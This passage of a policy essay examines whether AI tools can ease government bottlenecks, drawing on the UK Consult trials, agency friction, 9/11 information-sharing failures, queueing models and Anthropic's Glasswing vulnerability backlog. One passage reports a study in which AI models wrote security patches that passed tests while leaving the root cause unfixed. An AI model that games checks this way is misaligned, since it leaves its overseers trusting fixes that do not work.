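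Earlier technologies sometimes made agencies' records easier to review, but scarce experts still had to work through the added complexity. Caputo argues that AI can address that complexity directly by explaining technical material in plain terms and identifying the assumptions behind a conclusion. Courts and Congress could then question a huge record with little effort. Caputo also proposes that judges defer to agencies that have audited their AI systems to a set standard. Since one audit could cover many decisions, the work of oversight might grow more slowly than the agency's output.

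### Why cheaper knowledge flattens a hierarchy

The economist Luis Garicano supplied the standard argument for flatter organizations in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). Some problems at work are common and others are rare. Learning to solve a problem takes effort, and asking for help takes up the helper's time. Training everybody to solve everything would waste effort on problems that most of them will never meet, so workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to specialists, who pass the rarest ones further up.

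If knowledge becomes easier to get, workers can solve more problems themselves. They then refer fewer cases to managers, so each manager can serve more workers, and a layer of managers may have nothing left to do.

In an imaginary benefits agency, 1,000 caseworkers handle 10,000 cases a day. Staff at each level settle 80% of the cases that reach them and refer the rest, and each manager can deal with 20 cases a day. The agency then gives caseworkers a tool that lets them settle 98% of cases. They now refer only 200 a day, all of them cases that supervisors used to pass on, so the agency can send them straight to senior officials.

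| Level | Cases a day, before | Staff, before | Cases a day, after | Staff, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Supervisors | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Senior officials | 400 | 20 | 200 | 10 |
| Directors | 80 | 4 | 80 | 4 |
| Head of agency | 16 | 1 | 16 | 1 |

The number of managers falls from 125 to 15, and a whole layer of management disappears. The directors and the head still have the same amount of work, because the tool settles the more common referrals and they deal with the rarest. If the agency used its savings to take on ten times as many cases, the head would receive 160 a day but could settle only 20. Reducing the workload at the top requires a tool that can also handle the rarest cases. A superhuman tool might settle cases that staff refer upward because they don't know the answer, but it would not help with cases they refer because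 they lack the authority to choose.

Condensing, routing and translating information mainly make it easier to ask for help, which in Garicano's model leads workers to refer more problems upward. If a tool prepared each case so well that a supervisor could settle 40 a day, the agency would have less reason to equip caseworkers to decide for themselves. Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen found evidence for this in a 2014 study of American and European manufacturers. Software that gave plant managers and workers better information was associated with more autonomy for them, while internal communication networks were associated with less. AI that does an agency's information work could therefore send more decisions to the top, where attention is scarcest.

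Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs extended the model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), treating AI as a way to turn computing power into additional problem solvers. People move into specialist problem solving when AI knows about as much as a routine worker, and towards routine work, with AI answering their hard questions, when it knows as much as a specialist. Total output is higher when the AI can work through cases alone than when it can only advise. A superhuman tool could resemble an adviser if an official must open every case, or an independent worker if one instruction covers thousands of cases.

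Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, ask when an organization would save money by giving a person's task to AI. They compare the two costs, adding an allowance for risks such as unreliable work, regulatory breaches or reputational damage. They assume that the cost of AI rises no faster with ability than the cost of human skill does, since training an expert takes years and copying a trained model costs little. Under this assumption, their model predicts flatter hierarchies and wider spans of control, with middle managers especially exposed. Some organizations keep both people and AI because the risks vary by task.

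Banerjee and Singh call the cost assumption a premise rather than a finding. They also acknowledge that hierarchies exist partly to deal with exceptions, and that AI may process routine information well but fail on cases unlike those in its training. In another model they discuss, by Xu and colleagues, spans of control may not widen steadily as AI improves. The economics makes flatter agencies plausible, but how much flatter depends on the kinds of exceptions an agency faces.

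### The Consult trials

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to condense the responses. The software first lists the common themes in all the answers to a question, and a language model then assigns each answer to one or more themes.

In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested their own team's tool, Consult, on a live consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as botox and fillers. The consultation drew replies from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Four officials revised the list of themes before Consult applied it. Six officials then divided the answers among themselves and corrected the themes Consult had assigned.

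The Scottish reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of answers. Consult scored 0.76 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the tool adds a wrong theme or misses a right one. Two human reviewers in an earlier evaluation scored 0.81 against each other, so Consult came close to human agreement. But the Scottish reviewers saw Consult's choices before making their own, which may have raised its score.

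Makinson and colleagues call the effect on the ranking of themes negligible. But for the one question where they give full counts, Consult's most common theme came second in the reviewers' count. In four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places.

Checking took a median of 23 seconds per answer, but agreeing on the themes was slow. Officials found each round of revision as hard as the last, and the evaluation concluded that the process would not scale. Officials wanted some control over the list of themes because they knew which decisions the analysis had to inform. For example, they split a theme covering all legally protected characteristics into one for each. Deciding on the themes is what Liang calls specification, and officials still had to do it when they used Consult.

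A bigger test followed in the water sector. The Independent Water Commission's *Summary of Responses to the Call for Evidence* records more than 50,000 responses between February and April 2025. The UK government's October 2025 press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, reports that Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240 and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult's agreement with two groups of human reviewers scored 0.79 and 0.82, while the two groups' agreement with each other scored 0.74.

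According to the press release, Consult also agreed with at least one group 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. That comparison favours Consult because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one particular group. Consult still does better on F1 scores, which are a fairer basis for comparison.

Twenty-two hours comes to about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. At the Scottish median of 23 seconds, a full check would have taken roughly 320 hours. The Independent Water Commission's *Interim summary of responses* says the comparison with human reviewers used a sample. The government projects that Consult will save officials 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million, but neither trial measured hours saved against a team doing the same job without the tool.

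### What leaders never see

The main objection to this view, pressed by Farrell and Shalizi, is that whoever writes a summary decides what leaders never learn. The Scottish trial gives this objection some support. Reviewers used the label "Other", for a reason missing from the list of themes, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added the label, Consult had classified the person as giving no reason. A minister who read only Consult's counts would have thought that some people who made an unusual argument had made none.

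The software caused only part of the problem. Some of the "Other" labels were reviewers' mistakes or a way to record general hostility. Reviewers later found that most of the missing themes had been in Consult's original, longer list, but were lost when the tool shortened the list and officials revised it. They concluded that they should have trusted the first version more.

The best reply is that leaders already depend on summaries, and the existing ones are worse in some respects. Without Consult, a team usually draws up its themes from a subset of responses, so a theme found only in the others may be missed. AI also makes new summaries cheap. For £240, an official who distrusts one summary can order another that covers only disabled respondents, or one that lists every answer fitting no theme. If courts and legislators have the same access, as Caputo proposes, no single office controls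 what they see.

That works best when someone suspects what is missing, and each extra summary takes time to read. The water commission partly addressed the problem by having its team read stakeholders' submissions in full, which protected organized interests better than members of the public.

Officials could also read a random sample of the responses. At 23 seconds each, one person could read about 150 in an hour, which gives a 78% chance of seeing an argument made by one respondent in a hundred. If only one respondent in 50,000 has noticed a fatal flaw in the plan, the chance of finding that response is 0.3%, so officials would have to rely on the tool to flag it.

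## The view that law, incentives and rivalry between agencies are the limit

An AI tool might read 50,000 consultation responses and flag the one that exposes a fatal flaw in the government's plan. The official who receives that response may have spent two years on the plan and told a minister that it works. People who think incentives are the limit expect the official's stake in the plan to affect what happens next more than how well the tool reads.

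A made-up example shows how incentives can outweigh information. A benefits official must decide whether to install a security repair. Installing it has a 1% chance of interrupting payments, and leaving the flaw alone gives attackers a 5% chance of interrupting them. An interruption harms the public equally whatever its cause, so the official should install the repair. But the official would get 100 units of blame for an interruption caused by the repair and only 10 for one caused by an attack. The expected blame is 1 for installing the repair (1% of 100) and 0.5 for waiting (5% of 10), so an official trying to avoid blame will wait.

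Confirming both probabilities to three decimal places wouldn't change the official's decision. But if a tool writes a safer repair, with a 0.1% chance of failure, the expected blame for installing it falls to 0.1 and the official goes ahead. Better tools can sometimes overcome bad incentives, but those incentives can raise the standard a tool has to meet before anyone acts on its work.

### Better justifications

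Broughel, an economist who studies regulation, thinks AI could make government busier without making it more effective. Caputo expects AI to improve how agencies perceive and reason. Broughel argues that Caputo describes how agencies turn information into decisions but leaves out what officials want. If incentives stay the same, agencies may get better-looking justifications for decisions they would have made anyway.

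Broughel's main example is notice-and-comment rulemaking, the process that US agencies have followed since 1946. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, and issues the final rule with a statement of its basis. A court may strike the rule down if the agency ignored a significant comment. He argues that these public steps are largely formalities and that officials mostly shape the decision elsewhere. An agency that once needed months to defend a weak rule could have AI answer every comment in an afternoon, which would make the rule safer in court without improving it.

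The evidence that comments are a formality is mixed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 52 offices that write rules, and almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive change. However, the offices were describing their own conduct, and some of the changes may have been small. Broughel cites the survey and accepts that the process sometimes works well, but he worries that AI will damage the part that works.

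That part depends on comments being expensive. Suppose a detailed comment costs a company $20,000 in experts' and lawyers' time. The agency can infer that the company has at least that much at stake and probably knows something. If AI cuts the cost to $20, the agency can infer almost nothing about the sender from a polished comment. Broughel compares this to the economist George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer a low price for all of them, so owners of good cars stop selling. Agencies may likewise discount all comments, and people with real knowledge may stop sending them. Fake comments were common even before generative AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fabricated.

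An agency needs the signal less if it can check the comment itself. A superhuman tool could confirm that a cost estimate contains an arithmetic error no matter who pointed it out, but it would need a factory's records or a visit to confirm that the factory's filters clog every winter. Comments that take little effort to write therefore do the most harm when an agency needs local knowledge, which it can't get any other way.

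Caputo replies in a note published with Broughel's essay. He accepts that agencies might put on "scrutability theater", but argues that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to examine agencies' decisions directly. Officials who expected such scrutiny would have a reason to make decisions they could defend. Caputo concedes that this may not happen and would probably require changes in the law.

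His reply works best when the real reason for a decision has left evidence. In 2019 the US Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the census because the government's stated reason for adding it appeared contrived, which internal emails and testimony helped to show. AI could search such emails far faster than lawyers can, but only after a court orders the agency to hand them over, and it would find nothing about a deal officials made by phone. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports growing concern that agencies' own use of AI could make their decisions harder to explain and defend.

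### How safeguards harden

Officials can also waste good information without meaning to deceive. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, describes how sensible rules become stricter as they pass down a hierarchy. Her main example is the Federal Information Security Management Act, which offers government software teams about 300 security controls. Teams are supposed to choose the ones that suit their project, but Pahlka says agencies routinely make them implement all 300 before release, which adds months and sometimes years.

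Even a simple website needs approval from several layers of managers. Usually only the team that built it knows which security controls matter, so each manager has to trust people who may be far away and do unfamiliar work. Compliance officers risk blame if something goes wrong and gain little from a faster release. The team must complete the full list of controls unless everyone agrees to a shorter one. If eight people each independently approved a reasonable exemption 90% of the time, all eight would approve it only 43% of the time. Security also gets worse, because the team spends time on irrelevant controls that it could have used for testing.

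The same caution can keep experts out of government. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a contest to find flaws in Pentagon software, then applied for a job there. The personnel officer who read his résumé saw no connection between his programming experience and the job description, and rejected him. When the hiring team asked the personnel office to talk to him, the office advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years. He got the job after increasingly senior officials intervened. Agencies often let only personnel staff screen applicants, because that seems the safest defence against accusations of bias. Many officials believe the law requires this, but Pahlka says it does not.

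Pahlka expected safeguards on AI to become rigid in the same way. One official told researchers working on health data that certain programs could not use "algorithms", a word that covers almost any calculation. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for public consultation and a right to opt out. Read literally, the order might have let people refuse to have the Postal Service read the addresses on their envelopes by machine, as it has done since the 1960s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

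A superhuman tool could make rigid rules much easier to follow. If it could implement and document all 300 controls overnight, nobody would need to argue about exemptions. But officials would also lose their main reason to resist new controls, so the list might grow. The tool couldn't help with a rule that requires a human signature at each layer, or with a rule that forbids using the tool.

Pahlka argues from cases and long experience, and doesn't count how often agencies behave like this. The UK departments that used AI to search their own code in 2026 fixed every critical flaw they found, so rigidity does not stop every agency. *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay on US government readiness, also lists staff reluctance to take risks among the causes of slow adoption. But the other causes it lists include scarce technical talent, slow procurement and outdated computer systems, which better incentives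 alone would not fix.

### Technical friction between agencies

Work that involves several agencies meets obstacles that no single agency can remove. One is that agencies can interpret the same order differently. In an old American military joke about an order to secure a building, the Navy locks the doors and the Marines storm it. Agencies can also record the same information in different ways. Soldiers usually give a position as a grid reference, while sailors use latitude and longitude.

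AI can remove most of this friction. Converting coordinates is easy even without AI, and a language model can work out what "secure" means if it is given information about who wrote the order and why. A mistake could be serious, so a well-designed tool would prompt the sender to clarify when the meaning is unclear.

The armed services also lose time because their computer systems can't exchange data. The Pentagon has been trying to connect them since 2019 through Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) describes operations centres where analysts do what the Pentagon calls "swivel chair" analysis, turning from screen to screen to copy data by hand from several systems into another.

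Connecting the systems can bring large gains. After the US command for the Middle East adopted methods from the Pentagon's experiments, it told GAO that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. An Army corps that processed 55 targets a day believes advanced AI could raise the figure to 5,000. At that rate, about one every 17 seconds, the people approving the strikes would become the next constraint.

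Such successes have spread slowly. GAO found that the organizations running these experiments to connect the services had no common vocabulary or guidance, and that others had trouble repeating the results.

Some gaps between systems are intentional. Many classified networks are air-gapped, which means they have no physical connection to other networks. An agency can install a copy of a tool on each network, but the copies can't combine their information unless somebody approves a transfer. A better model can't cross the gap either, and if it found a way, the agency would treat that as a security breach.

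### Legal friction

People who need to transfer data may lack the authority to approve the transfer. GAO found that the military departments can classify data but can't authorize the necessary transfers between classification levels. Officials told GAO that this caused some of the largest delays in sharing. Once someone marks a document as closed to foreigners, changing the label is hard even if everyone agrees it was a mistake. The officials GAO interviewed knew of nobody working on the problem, and the leaders of the joint effort said it was beyond their remit.

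Working with allies requires another set of permissions. The United States may have agreements to share data with both Australia and Japan, but it can't put them on the same network unless they also have an agreement with each other. A ten-country coalition that relied on two-way agreements would need 45, and the United States could sign only nine. AI could draft and translate all 45, but each pair of governments would still have to consent.

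The Pentagon's inspector general examined this part of the effort in *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025). The Pentagon wants to replace many separate networks with one on which each file has a label showing who may open it. The inspector general found that the technology was developing faster than the policy. The Pentagon had no standard for the labels, and its plan might not comply with its own rules on sharing with foreign partners. It also lacked a standard way to judge whether such a network was safe. A committee approved one in March 2025, eleven months after the first draft.

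A superhuman tool could label millions of files in a day, but only after officials had decided what the labels meant. It could also suggest which secret files no longer needed protection, though someone would still need the authority to declassify them.

Privacy law creates similar obstacles within civilian government. A 2021 presidential order required US agencies to assess whether their programmes treated people fairly. Pahlka cites a study of 25 agencies' plans in which 21 agencies reported serious problems with the data they needed, largely because of laws that protect privacy and limit paperwork for the public. Tools might make some sharing less intrusive, for instance by comparing tax and benefit records and reporting only how many people appear in both. Legislators might then allow more comparisons, but the tools couldn't lawfully run those until they did.

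Unlike limits on attention, legal limits may stay in place however good the tools become, but a legislature can remove one in a day if enough of its members agree.

### Political friction

It is hard to get agreement to remove an obstacle when somebody benefits from it. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison described government decisions as the result of bargaining among officials whose views depend partly on which agency they represent. In October 1962 the CIA and the Air Force argued over whose pilots would fly U-2 spy planes over western Cuba. Allison saw the dispute as one cause of a ten-day delay before the flight that photographed the missiles. Later historians put more weight on the government's fear of losing a plane. On either account, a superhuman AI tool for analysing photographs could not have found the missiles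 sooner, because there were no photographs to analyse before the flight.

James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) argues that agencies guard their turf because they often value autonomy more than a bigger budget, and will refuse new work that threatens their autonomy. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for years, partly because he feared it would corrupt his agents. Sharing an AI tool's findings can threaten autonomy too, since another agency may claim the problem as its own or show that the first agency handled it badly.

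GAO's audits of the joint command effort describe something similar. *Battle Management* (2023) found that the effort was in its early stages and that its strategy set out only broad goals. Two years later the Pentagon had requested more than $1.4 billion for one year's work, but still had no framework for guiding investment or measuring progress. Each service typically put its own programmes ahead of joint ones. The Pentagon fully accepted two of GAO's three recommendations and partly accepted the other. GAO's web page for the audit lists all three as open.

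The Army has moved faster on a network of its own. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), the Army reorganized the offices responsible in October 2025 to match the four layers of the new system, and tests early in 2026 integrated data with key partners. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but has no detailed schedule or estimate of the total cost. Nobody running the joint effort had the power to reorganize offices across all the services as the Army did with its own. That may explain much of the difference in speed, although connecting every service is also harder.

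AI may make some political disputes easier to settle. If two services disagree about which sensor finds more targets, a tool can compare the sensors, but it can't settle how much money each service should get, because that depends on which missions matter most. AI may even prolong the argument over money. Farrell and Shalizi point out, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that language models are very good at explaining how an office's work serves the organization's wider goals. A senior Pentagon official wants staff to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. Each service could use the same agents to show that its own programme already fits the strategy.

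Politics may also end a successful service. Pahlka praised Direct File, a free service that let Americans file their taxes directly with the government. In the pilot, 90% of surveyed users rated their experience excellent or above average. The Trump administration dropped the service before the 2026 filing season.

### Before and after September 11

The failure to share information before the attacks of September 11, 2001, is a useful test of this view because the US government later changed both laws and incentives. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report says the CIA learned in January 2000 that Khalid al Mihdhar, a suspected member of al Qaeda, held a US visa, and in March that his associate Nawaf al Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The Commission found that the CIA neither put the men on a watchlist nor told the FBI.

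By late August 2001, the FBI was looking for Mihdhar. An FBI analyst told an agent on a related criminal case that he couldn't join the search because Justice Department rules separated intelligence from criminal investigations. About two weeks later, Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The Commission concluded that the rules did allow the agent to take part. It also found that officials had misunderstood and misapplied the rules almost since they took effect in 1995, much as Pahlka would expect.

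A tool with access to both agencies' files could probably have connected the names within minutes, but getting it that access would have been the hard part. The Commission observed that officials risked punishment for sharing information and got little reward for it, while nobody was punished for keeping too much secret. It wanted agencies to replace a "need-to-know" culture with a "need-to-share" one.

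Congress and the courts removed most of the legal barrier by the end of 2002. A 2004 law created a director of national intelligence and gave a firm legal basis to a counterterrorism centre where analysts from many agencies work together. Intelligence agencies later required experience outside one's own agency for promotion to many senior posts, copying a 1986 law that did the same for generals and admirals. GAO put the sharing of terrorism-related information on its list of high-risk government problems in 2005 and took it off in 2017. People greatly reduced both legal and political friction without superhuman tools, though it took them more than a decade.

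Even with permission to see the files, analysts could fail to connect the facts in them. On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him the month before. A White House review found that analysts had access to the relevant facts but had not put them together, because the facts were scattered through a mass of other data. A misspelling of his name also led the State Department to think at first that he had no visa. AI tools are well suited to both problems, but in 2001 they would have needed the permission to see the files that analysts had by 2009.

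### Canter's failed initiative

Most initiatives fail less dramatically. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) describes one that came to him when he was a Pentagon planner. It was meant to merge separate streams of operational and intelligence reports into a new decision-support tool by a fixed date. Canter divides staff work into five stages, and the initiative went wrong at every one.

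The project began with a memo that the department's deputy signed days before leaving office. The memo named no contacts, so no senior official was responsible for the project after the deputy left. Software could have prompted the deputy to fill in the missing names, but Canter doesn't think it could have taken responsibility for the project.

The task then went to the wrong office several times, sat for days each time, and reached Canter weeks late. He thinks automation would reliably have fixed this, since AI tools should route work faster and more accurately than people.

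The analysis was inadequate because the proposal had no clear precedent. Canter considers analysis the riskiest stage to automate, since staff who hand over their thinking may be unable to explain their conclusions. He thinks they should frame the problem first and then use AI to look for weaknesses. An AI tool that produced objections to the proposal might have helped the people who came up with it.

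The project's planned deliverables relied on technical infrastructure that didn't exist. They also required senior executives to produce burdensome reports, which gave them a reason to oppose it. Automation could have produced the documents faster, but it couldn't have supplied the money the project lacked or an understanding of how the executives would react.

The plan included rigorous measures of progress for the last stage, implementation, but no standing group to review them. An AI agent could have collected updates and written status reports, but in Canter's words, automation "can't force people to care".

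He concludes that automation would have improved parts of the process, such as assignment and analysis, but not the outcome. It might even have made a bad idea look more legitimate. This is one case, told by a participant, and his own account suggests that the outcome would have been somewhat better with AI. A good tool might have shown on the first day that the infrastructure didn't exist and that nobody owned the project. The Pentagon could then have cancelled it weeks earlier or found it a sponsor. If AI had also written most of the reports, the executives would have had less reason to resist.

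Canter is optimistic about automating staff work. He expects AI agents to handle several stages at once, with one looking for impossible requirements while another alerts the offices concerned. He also thinks a tool could recognize when waiting for every office to agree would do more harm than leaving some out. Skipping them would save time, but he warns that it is politically dangerous and that the project could lose support.

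### Friction on purpose

The offices that an AI tool bypasses may exist to raise objections. In a 1926 dissent, Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the separation of powers was adopted "not to promote efficiency but to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power". Legislatures, courts and independent agencies slow the state so that no one person can direct all of it. Officials who can refuse an order also help prevent this.

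Some limits on sharing data are meant to prevent abuse. Congress tightened the secrecy of tax records in 1976, after President Nixon's White House had tried to use them against his opponents. A tool that combined tax, health and police records might catch more fraud, but it would also give a future president more to misuse. Sharing also creates security risks. In 2010 the Army analyst Chelsea Manning copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network that the government had opened to more users, partly to improve sharing. In response, the State Department cut off that network's access to its cables.

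The same rule can create both useful and pointless friction. The rules that confused the FBI in 2001 existed to stop prosecutors from using intelligence warrants to avoid the stricter requirements of criminal ones. AI could help trace what each rule was for and which cases it was never meant to cover, but legislators and judges would have to decide which protections to keep.

Faster tools may also weaken safeguards even if nobody changes them. If an agency needs six months to cancel a million people's benefits, a court that takes two months to hear a challenge can protect most of them. If the agency can do it overnight, the court has to halt the cancellations in advance or try to undo them afterwards.

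## Does human checking have to grow with output?

An agency with the authority and will to act on its tools' work must still find out which of that work is right. If officials have to check a fixed share of it, as Liang's model assumes, ten times the output requires ten times the checking. They could avoid this increase if machines did the checking, or if a tool could safely select which outputs officials never see.

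### Simon's printers

Simon argued in a 1971 talk that a new information system saves attention only if it condenses information. *Information and Attention*, a blog post about the talk, quotes his summary that a good system "listens and thinks more than it speaks". He wanted designers to ask how much information a system could keep away from people, instead of what information it would supply. A system can do this by storing information until somebody needs it, or by turning it into something that takes less time to read.

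His example of getting this wrong was a foreign ministry, in a passage reproduced in Caulfield's *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (2018). At busy times, the ministry's teletypes fell behind in printing incoming cables, so the ministry replaced them with much faster line printers. Apparently no one asked whether the people who read the cables, up to the foreign minister, could keep up with the printers. The new machines may still have helped in a crisis, because an urgent cable no longer had to wait for routine ones to print, but someone then had to find it in a bigger pile.

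The test is stricter than it first appears, because Simon counted only information that other people used to receive. A tool that condenses a million lines of code into a one-page report still adds a page to somebody's reading if nobody was reading that code before. Many superhuman tools will add reading in this way, since much of their value lies in examining things that people never had time to examine.

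### Queues and filters

Delays become serious well before an office reaches its limit. Suppose an office can check 100 items a day and the items arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, where the time each check takes also varies at random, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its check is

time in days = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

At 80 arrivals a day, an item takes 24 minutes, or a twentieth of an eight-hour day. At 95 it takes a fifth of a day, and at 99 a full day. Going from 80 to 99 increases the workload by less than a quarter but makes the wait 20 times as long. The delay grows this fast because items arrive in bunches, and an office that is nearly always busy has little quiet time to catch up.

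The formula stops working at 100 arrivals a day, because the queue then never reaches a stable length. If new tools send the office 1,000 items a day, the backlog grows by 900 a day. After 20 working days it holds 18,000 items, which would take 180 days to clear even if nothing else arrived.

If 10 of the 1,000 items matter, a filtering tool might pass on 50 items, including 9 of those 10. Staff can then clear the queue at an average of about ten minutes per item, but the office misses one important item a day.

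That is much better than having no filter. An office that checks 100 of the 1,000 items in order of arrival finds one important item a day on average, and the other nine join the backlog. Managers can see the backlog and search it, though, while nobody is likely to search the items that a filter has rejected. If officials used 40 of their 50 spare checks each day on a random sample of the 950 rejected items, they would find the important item among them about once every 24 days.

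The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who spoke alongside Simon in 1971, suggested another remedy, which Caulfield summarizes as building in some redundancy so that one bottleneck can't eliminate relevant information. Suppose the office adds a second filter that is equally good but makes its mistakes independently, and checks whatever either filter passes. Officials now see about 90 items a day and lose an important one only every ten days. The average item takes a tenth of a day. But two filters built on the same AI model would probably miss many of the same things, so the second might add little.

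A filter also has to improve as output grows. If the tools produce 10,000 items a day, a filter that passes 5% sends officials 500, which is again more than they can check. Passing only 0.5%, or 50 items, would solve the problem if there were still only ten important ones. But if ten times the output brings 100 important items, a filter that catches 90 of them has to pass at least 90 items, even with no false alarms. Human checking therefore has to grow with the number of important items and false alarms, which may grow much more slowly than total output.

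### The Glasswing backlog

In computer security, machines have started finding flaws faster than people can check them. Publicly recorded software flaws each get a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 CVEs published in the year to 9 November. The French site Clubic reported that the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025.

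Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, uses the company's strongest models to search important software for flaws. Much of that software is open source, and small teams maintain it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks each finding from discovery to repair. The table compares the dashboard's November figures with those that Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reported in the spring.

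| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates the models produced about 91 new candidate flaws a day, while the firms reviewed 27. The backlog grew by about 64 a day, to more than 31,000. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says the firms have confirmed many flaws that nobody has yet had the capacity to report.

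The table also shows that people's work grew faster than the models' output, though people were still far behind. Candidates rose by 65%, while reviews more than tripled and repairs rose more than sixfold. Repairs lag behind reports, so some of the increase in repairs may reflect flaws reported before May.

VulnCheck judges the record much more harshly. Its researcher Patrick Garrity relied on Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, which marked only 217 as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the ledger listed another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. VulnCheck found that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September, while total findings had grown by nearly 12,000.

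KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, explains the gap between 217 and 629. The 629 are all the flaws for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report, and only 217 of them are marked "fixed" in the ledger. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Even by the larger count, maintainers had repaired only one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

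Garrity also objects that the ledger contains 1,654 duplicates, which he takes as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the duplicates are better evidence that Anthropic condensed its findings poorly. More than a fifth of the ledger's entries repeated another entry, and some reached maintainers before anyone noticed they were duplicates.

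### Who does the checking

Anthropic responded to the shortage of reviewers partly by shifting the checking to software maintainers. In October it opened a free scanning service for open-source projects, which sends findings directly to their maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates by then and remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity". According to Poireault, Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything.

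Maintainers know their own code, so they may check a report faster than an outsider could, but they also have other things to do. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed, VulnCheck lists nine as undecided. Curl rejected 19 of the other 25 because they were not vulnerabilities, and the remaining six were minor.

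The outside firms, by contrast, had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. One reason for the difference may be that many of the reports to curl had skipped that review. Another is that the firms' figure counts real bugs that a maintainer doesn't intend to fix, for example because the affected code can't normally be reached. A security firm can determine whether a bug exists, but whether it matters depends on how people use the program.

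The models are less reliable on that second question. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated the severity of 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer who has time for only a tenth of the reports can't use Claude's ratings to choose which ones to read, because almost all of them are rated high or critical.

In late October, the curl project began requiring security reports of low and medium severity to be posted publicly, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This lets other volunteers share the work, but attackers may see a minor flaw before anyone has fixed it.

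KIberblick takes the opposite approach in its own small flaw-finding project, checking each finding and attaching a reproducible demonstration before a maintainer sees it. Maintainers have repaired 80% of the project's 120 findings. The site has an interest in that comparison, and 120 careful reports are weak evidence of how 38,000 would fare. The results do suggest that maintainers act on reports that take little effort to check.

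### Less time to check

Findings in a backlog also lose their value sooner now. By convention, someone who reports a flaw privately gives the maintainer about 90 days before publishing it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. The 90-day convention assumed that nobody else was likely to find the same bug soon. Anthropic now sees different searchers finding the same bugs more often, and an attacker's model may find any flaw that another model can find.

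The company acknowledges that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include a fix with each report where possible, and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. Deadlines can be longer for flaws in systems that are hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

A ready-made repair saves work only if it is sound. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, to repair six serious and complicated security flaws. The models seldom blocked every known attack without changing what the program did. Some of their repairs passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The researchers work for the security company 1Password, they chose hard cases, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested. Their result still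 matters for agencies that hope to replace human checks with automatic tests, because a tool that tries to pass a test can succeed without solving the problem.

Hurried repairs can also break things. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. But organizations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, and the director of national intelligence blamed the security agency's outage on such patching. An office that clears its queue by checking less carefully may pass problems on to whoever depends on its systems.

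### How the US flaw database coped

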